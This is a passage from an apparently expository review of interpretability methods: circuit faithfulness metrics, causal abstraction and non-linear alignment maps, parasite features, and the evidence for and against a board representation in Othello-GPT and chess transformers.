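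Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot distinguish a component that detects one from a component that detects the other. It can also miss components that work against the behaviour. Suppose one head promotes the right answer and another partly suppresses it. If the hypothesis leaves out the second head, the experimenter is free to scramble that head's output, which may remove the suppression. The network then performs better than it should, so the incomplete hypothesis looks complete.

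Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote in a review that explanations scored badly because they were poor, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model. A reply to the review said that some explanations had held up well, including those of modular addition in small networks.

### What makes a good circuit

Many researchers make a more limited claim, that a particular circuit performs a task. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections. To test it, they ablate everything else and see how much of the behaviour remains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

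faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full network − score with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Completeness is the same formula applied to the rest of the network with the circuit ablated, so its ideal value is 0. For example, if the full network favours the right answer by 4 units, the circuit alone by 3.6, the rest of the network by 1.2, and the fully ablated network by 0, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.3. The circuit can do most of the task, but components outside the circuit can also do some of it.

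The third criterion, minimality, is that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Redundancy makes this difficult to test. In the earlier network, where both hidden units copy the input and the output is the larger of the two, either unit alone has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value, because the other unit still produces the same output. A circuit with both units has the ideal faithfulness of 1 and completeness of 0, yet removing either one doesn't change the output. Researchers therefore usually test whether a component matters after removing some of the others. In this network, removing either unit changes the output once the other is gone, so both belong in the circuit.

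All of these scores depend on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. The circuit's faithfulness score changed when the researchers ablated connections instead of whole components. The score was lower when they replaced activations with resampled ones than with means, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole components. It also rose when they used more sentences to calculate the means.

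These differences arise partly because the choice of ablation changes what the circuit has to do. Replacing the other components' outputs with their averages over similar sentences with other names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. Setting those outputs to zero removes that information. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the ablation as well as the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments using mean ablation for this reason.

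### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

IIA depends on the alignment map as well as the network. DAS normally allows only rotations of the state, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

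- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of sentences.
- Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The addition example shows why such a map exists. Because every input has its own state, the map can work like a look-up table. It can label the state for (4, 5, 7) with P = 9, and send the combination of P = 9 and z = 3 to any state that makes the network output 12. Another map can label the same states with Q and send the corresponding combination to a state that makes it output 13. Both algorithms then pass every test however the network adds numbers, which is the same problem that perfect probes have.

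Such maps can also be found in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps for the task of choosing between two names, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% on models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

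The researchers call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but allowing any map makes a perfect match uninformative about the network. Researchers have no principled way to decide which maps to allow between these extremes.

### The case for restricted maps

Geiger and colleagues defend some restriction on the map because they want an explanation to support prediction and generalisation, and a map that matches everything supports neither. Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the network must decide whether both pairs match or both differ. In a network built by hand for this task, two units can represent whether the first pair matches. One holds x₁ − x₂ and the other holds x₂ − x₁, with negative values set to 0, so the units are equal only when the inputs are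 equal.

In a network trained on the task, no group of units played this role, but the algorithm fitted well after a rotation of the state. A rotation is a modest change, and later layers can easily read a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though they cite a small recurrent network that stores sequences this way.

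Results from training also favour linear maps. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the names task at about step 3,000. A linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map's IIA was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot formally justify counting it in favour of linear maps. They also note that a linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

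Testing on held-out cases helps if they differ enough from the training cases. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low when the test names had not appeared in training. The maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of finding their order.

### When linear maps fail too

A linear map can pass a held-out test and still be wrong. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a rule that no competent model of English should follow, that "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" takes a plural one. In Pythia-1B, one direction separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another changes the number of the verb. A linear map can join these directions so that swapping the subject's gender moves the state along the direction that changes the verb. On held-out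 sentences, the swaps strongly favoured the verb that the false rule predicted.

This resembles the dormant path found with DAS, but here the direction that changes the output can be one the network normally uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the joined directions a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever the two directions exist and the states are separated widely enough along them. A rotation can also create one under stricter conditions.

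The example about gender from Sutter, Yao and colleagues is harmless because nobody would believe it, but their example about addition is more worrying. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model also does this, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which solves more than 99% of these sums. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed slightly more freedom by adding a linear map on just two coordinates after the rotation, and the swaps then worked well.

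Tests suggest that the two dimensions are not the model's carry. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1%. Other components might have compensated, so this is strong evidence but not proof. Interventions using the same information about carrying could also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition requires.

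The third check was to move the state around in the two dimensions and record the output at each point. With real subject–verb agreement, natural states for singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. With the carry, the two groups of natural states were separate, but both lay in a single region that gave the same answer throughout. The direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

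Fitting a map to a rule known to be false is a useful control for any such method, much as random labels are for probes. If the false rule gets a high IIA, a similar score for the proposed algorithm is only weak evidence that the network implements it.

### Many explanations of one network

Networks with the same score can use different methods, and many explanations can also fit a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit.

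They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own. For each one, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings. They also started from two algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both fitted with a perfect IIA, in 159 different places in total.

Increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline was no longer clear beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, a search of only the last few layers found 3,209 circuits.

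These numbers probably overstate how much the explanations disagree, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. The test for circuits was also quite weak, because it required only that the circuit alone give the right output (faithfulness), not completeness or minimality. But stricter standards would not obviously leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one, and the 159 matches had already passed a test based on interventions.

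One response is to accept several explanations if each helps people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they agree about everything that matters to the user, but it does not help when they disagree about the effect of an untried intervention, such as removing a component.

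The best-fitting explanation is not always the most useful. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one pair that it wrongly treats as a match. An algorithm that includes this mistake fits the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simpler algorithm without the mistake may still explain more, and it lets us say that the network misrepresents that pair.

### Known answers and shared tests

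One way to check a method is to apply it to a network whose algorithm is known. In the hand-built network for comparing pairs, a good method should find the two units that represent whether the first pair matches, and reject other algorithms. But trained networks usually spread information over many units, so a method that works on a hand-built network may fail on a trained one. Random networks and deliberately false rules can also test a method, because any algorithm it finds there must be wrong.

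Shared benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. The carry experiment used a task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. MIB's algorithm for two-digit addition has separate variables for the units, the tens and the carry, but it is only a hypothesis about how a pretrained model adds. If the model does not use a carry in this way, a method that creates a parasite feature will score higher than one that correctly finds nothing. Such a benchmark should therefore also test whether the network depends on what the method found.

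Differences between methods may also be due to chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that IIA and similar scores are averages over a sample of inputs and interventions, but researchers often report them without a margin of error. A simple bound gives the number of swaps needed for a margin of ±ε with 95% confidence:

n = ln(40) / (2ε²)

A margin of 5 percentage points requires 738 swaps, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400. This assumes the researchers fix the number of swaps in advance. If they check the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good, they need wider intervals. Asiaee provides intervals that remain valid under such checking. A version that adapts to the variation in the data needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simplest one. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 circuits, the data did not support some apparent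 differences between methods.

The claim that a network matches an algorithm is also specific to the interventions tested. Swapping each of the algorithm's variables with 10% probability tests mild changes, while 50% probability tests much more severe ones. A network can match the algorithm well in one case and badly in the other, and a narrow margin of error will not reveal this.

Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict new cases. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used AI agents to find surprising behaviour in language models and to test explanations of it by editing the prompts. Agents with tools that read the models' activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools may still reveal things that prompt edits do not test.

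### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 asked researchers to be more explicit about what their experiments can establish. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want every paper that makes a causal claim to list its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports that claim and not a rival one. Each such paper should also test at least one of these assumptions and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false.

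A high IIA in the carry experiment supports the claim that the model uses a carry, but only if the map has not joined two unrelated directions. Removing the directions tests this assumption. Accuracy hardly fell when they were removed, so the results support only the claim that researchers can control the answer by changing those directions.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Five used a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three more did so in part. Six of the ten did discuss some assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the figures cannot be generalised to the field. A second check of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but this is weak evidence because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. The coders agreed in only 57%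 of cases on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to match each claim to its level of evidence and to say which explanations the evidence cannot separate, a set they call an equivalence class. In the addition example, swaps from the source (4, 5, 7) leave "adds y and z first" and "adds x and z first" in the same class, while swaps from (3, 5, 7) separate them. If a review's topic always changes along with its sentiment, no analysis of those reviews can show which of the two a direction represents. The usual evidence for a circuit is that ablating certain components changes the output on the tested prompts. This supports a claim about that ablation, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the only place where the network performs the task.

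The main objection comes from researchers who prefer to judge methods by their practical results. If a probe catches harmful requests or an edit prevents a bad answer, they see little reason to ask whether the explanation behind it is unique. Shlegeris similarly recommends measuring performance on practical tasks instead of the faithfulness of explanations. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task does not show when a method will work elsewhere, and that causal assumptions can help predict this. Their reply is stronger when conditions change after testing than when engineers can keep testing the method in the conditions where they use it.

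A second difficulty is that some assumptions may be impossible to check. No experiment on a large model can try every intervention, and Méloux and colleagues warn that the conditions needed for a unique explanation may be unrealistic. Listing assumptions could then become a formality, with papers copying the same list. Lin and Liu's requirement to test at least one assumption makes this less likely, but researchers can still choose the easiest one. Economists have stated their identification assumptions for decades and still argue about them, though readers can at least see which assumption is in dispute.

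## Othello-GPT under each kind of test

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict the next move in a game from the earlier moves. Each move was represented by one of 60 symbols, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The network was never given a board, the rules, or any information about which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. Most later studies examine the first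 version.

### What legal moves leave open

On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain the first version's low error rate, because it was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

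The score does not show how the network finds legal moves. It might compute the state of the board and then identify squares where a disc would trap an opponent's disc, or it might use regularities in the order of moves that usually give the right answer. Requiring only the top choice to be legal is also an easy test, because the network needs to find just one legal square. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the model generate 1,000 whole games, sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 115 of the games contained an illegal move.

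### Finding the board in the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares misclassified at each network's best layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Non-linear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

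Training the network on random games lowered the linear probe's error by only 6 percentage points but the non-linear probe's by 24. The non-linear probe did barely better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its greater capacity alone does not explain the larger drop. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially non-linear way.

Linear probes had scored poorly because of the labels they were trained on. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. With these labels a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most 75.0% for black and white. The rules are the same for both players, so the network can predict legal moves without representing absolute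 colours. "Mine" switches between black and white every turn, so a probe for colour must combine the "mine" or "yours" label with whose turn it is. A weighted sum cannot do this, just as it cannot tell whether the two inputs of the two-unit network differ.

Nanda and colleagues' baseline helps little in judging the 99.6%, because their probes of an untrained network were right only 34–37% of the time, which is worse than always answering "empty". Garg provides a better comparison, a floor computed from the move list by a predictor that receives who placed each disc and how long ago but does not compute which discs changed colour. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board.

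| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 80% | 74% | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 81% | 99% | 92% |

A linear probe for black and white therefore gives no evidence that the network tracks captures, even though the probe's accuracy is far above chance. The probe for "mine" and "yours" gives strong evidence that it does. Li and colleagues trained the non-linear probe on much more data than Garg did, and their accuracy of 98.3% would cover about nine tenths of the same gap.

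Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found very similar board features in all of them. This makes it more certain that the board information is present.

### Editing a square

To test for use, Li and colleagues changed one square in the network's internal state and left the list of moves alone:

1. Run the network on an unfinished game as far as layer 4, and take the activations at the latest move.
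2. Adjust those activations in small steps until the non-linear probe reports the chosen square as the other colour.
3. Run the next layer, adjust its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
4. Compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

The edit has to be repeated because later layers also use the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. Editing five layers, starting at layer 4, worked best.

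The score compares the network's N highest-rated moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, and counts the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. Each illegal move included leaves out a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means the top N moves were exactly the legal ones in at least 94% of cases. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

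Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradual adjustment with steering. At every layer they added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at that square.

| Edit | Errors, no edit | Errors, non-linear probe | Errors, adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is good evidence that the model uses these directions. The researchers had trained the probes only to read the board, so the directions are less suspect than those found by distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that change the output. The effect is also specific, since general damage to the model would not produce the legal moves of a different board. However, editing too few layers failed. Nanda and colleagues suggest that information from earlier layers, or self-repair, may undo such edits.

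Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as expected if it had learned some strategy. The network therefore seems to follow the rules of Othello quite closely when it predicts moves from the board, at least in the first version. But the edits overwrite the board after the network has computed it, so they don't test how it computed the board from the moves.

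### Many local rules

An ordinary program would update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It has to work out the board from the move list by a method that takes fewer steps.

Part of that method is simple. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares the players have used, and some heads attend only to one player's moves. After this step, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The model works out captures later, but even these need surprisingly few layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for the board succeeds on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

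In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that the network had learned "a bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules rather than one general procedure. A made-up example of such a rule is "if the last move was A4 and the opponent holds B4 and C4, mark B4 as captured". A general procedure would apply the same test along every line of the board. Cao and colleagues describe one mechanism that Lin's group found, a neuron in an early layer that responds to a capturing move and changes the colour of the captured discs in the network's representation. They also cite a 2025 study in which Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron and found that neurons for the capturing rule were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

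The network does not always need the complete board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which a probe recovered all 64 squares and the earliest at which the network's predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe recovered the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when they required the probe to recover only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made each move legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a crude rule may be enough.

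Editing the board still reduced the errors in these positions from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits contribute to the answer, or that early layers compute a rough answer that later layers correct using the board. In either case, the output depends only partly on the board.

### Championship games and new tasks

The study that tested taxi routes with detours also tested Othello models. Cao and colleagues report its main result, which was that the model trained on championship games might accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. That model also produced mostly invalid games when random legal moves replaced even a small share of its own. The model trained on random games did not have these problems.

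Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a model trained to predict their games gains little accuracy by distinguishing bad moves from illegal ones. But there were also nearly 180 times as many random games, so the comparison does not separate the effect of random play from the effect of more data.

In a test by Vafa and colleagues, even the better kind of training did not make a transformer generalise reliably by board. They used their inductive bias probe, this time fine-tuning copies of each model on small tasks that assigned each board a random answer. The probe gives two scores, and both are 1 for a model that generalises by board.

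| Transformer | Same board, same answer (R-IB) | Different board, different answer (D-IB) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained before the tasks | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict moves left the first score unchanged and lowered the second. The trained model was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. Its D-IB was 0.458 for these pairs and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The model was therefore grouping boards partly by their legal moves.

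These tasks are artificial, and the inputs were all openings of at most ten moves. On more natural questions, earlier training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% in predicting which colour has more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% in predicting whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half. Fine-tuning can evidently use information about the board, but the trained model did not tend to treat each whole board as a distinct state.

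Probes recover the squares that don't affect the next move better than chance, but less accurately than the squares that do. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers an explanation. Training to predict the next move directly rewards the network for representing the squares that affect that move. The network learns the other squares indirectly, because they will matter later in the game or because the same circuits handle both kinds.

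### Changing the rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games at once. They paired ordinary Othello with three variants:

- **Ends only.** A move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line.
- **Deletion.** Trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour.
- **New symbols.** The rules are the same, but each square has a different symbol.

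The networks reused their representation of the board across games. Directions from probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in a variant almost as well as that variant's own directions. With new symbols, the two sets of directions looked unrelated, but after the researchers rotated one set, their average similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Applying one such rotation to the activations of an ordinary game made the network predict the right moves in the new symbols, so the representation of the board is not tied to particular symbols.

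A separate circuit in layers 4 and 5 helped determine which game's rules the model followed. The researchers tested it on openings that were legal in both ordinary Othello and the ends-only game, and looked at the probability the model gave to moves that were legal in only one of them. Moves legal in ordinary Othello received 48% of that probability. Steering the circuit raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, while steering the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

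This is some of the best evidence about how the networks are organised, because it separates the part that represents the board from the part that selects the rules. It does not show that either part uses a general procedure. The networks also stopped representing a board when it was seldom needed. Some sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and the deletion game, but random play in the deletion game almost never produces them. On these sequences, probes recovered the ordinary board with 99% accuracy and the deletion board with only 67%.

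### Detecting and forcing illegal moves

Cao and colleagues inserted single illegal moves into legal games and trained linear probes on Othello-GPT's layer 5 activations. Each illegal move was on an occupied square, on an empty square where it trapped no discs, or on a square that would have been legal for the other player. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy. Another classified moves as legal or as one of the three illegal kinds with 77.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%.

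They also built a detector of illegal moves that needed no labelled examples. It measured how much the activations changed from one turn to the next, and it ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, or 75% with sparse autoencoder features. They acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational. Some of these results may not require the network to represent the board, because a move to an occupied square appears in the move list as a repeated symbol.

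In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and tested them against an opponent that played legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the most games made legal predictions between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. But a model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of games against this opponent, and in 67.3% against one that played at random.

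A model trained on 16 million human games had a much lower failure rate, below 40%, but the rate rose to 86.4% when each game began with 60 random moves. Many of the chess models also became unreliable as soon as a game went beyond 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data, whereas a procedure that depended only on the board would not fail at that point.

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board a probe recovers has no causal role in most of their models. For the model trained on 10 million random games, an opponent that tried to make the probe wrong caused fewer illegal moves than random play did (54.1% against 67.3%). Only 14.4% of those illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe recovered, so a mistaken board seldom explained the error. The direction that would most improve the probe was almost perpendicular to the one that would most improve the next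 prediction.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from editing Othello-GPT. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular as well. The probes read only the last layer, by which point a network may have finished using the board. The researchers also did not edit the board to see whether the moves changed. The forced errors are much stronger evidence against the claim that these models follow the rules of chess in general, but the models could still be using a board.

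### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the findings are compatible because they concern different steps. Local rules can turn the moves into a board, and later layers can use that board to find legal moves. An edit replaces the board those rules produced, and the later layers respond to the new board regardless of how the old one was computed. Poor transfer is also compatible with this, because by the end of the network the activations serve mainly to rank the next moves, so fine-tuning on a few examples may easily learn the set of legal moves instead of the board.

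| Finding | Present | Used | Organised like the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for "mine" and "yours" | For | | |
| Edits to single squares | For | For | For, from board to moves |
| Local rules, and moves before board | | Not the only route | Against, from moves to board |
| Championship model's inconsistent answers | | | Against |
| Transfer to random tasks | | | Against |
| MetaOthello | For | For | For, in separating board from rules |
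| Detection of illegal moves | For legality | | |
| Forced errors in chess | | | Against |

Part of the remaining dispute is about the term "world model". Chawla and colleagues use it for any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the game state, and Othello-GPT clearly has one. Vafa and colleagues expect a model that has learned the game to generalise according to the board state on a new task, and their transformer did not.

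How the patchwork fails is also an open question. If Othello-GPT computes the board with local rules, an opponent like the one in the chess study should be able to find positions where a rule gives the wrong result. If a probe then decoded a wrong board before an illegal move, that would point to a fault in the rules that compute the board, while a correct board would point to the step from board to moves or to a route that bypasses the board.
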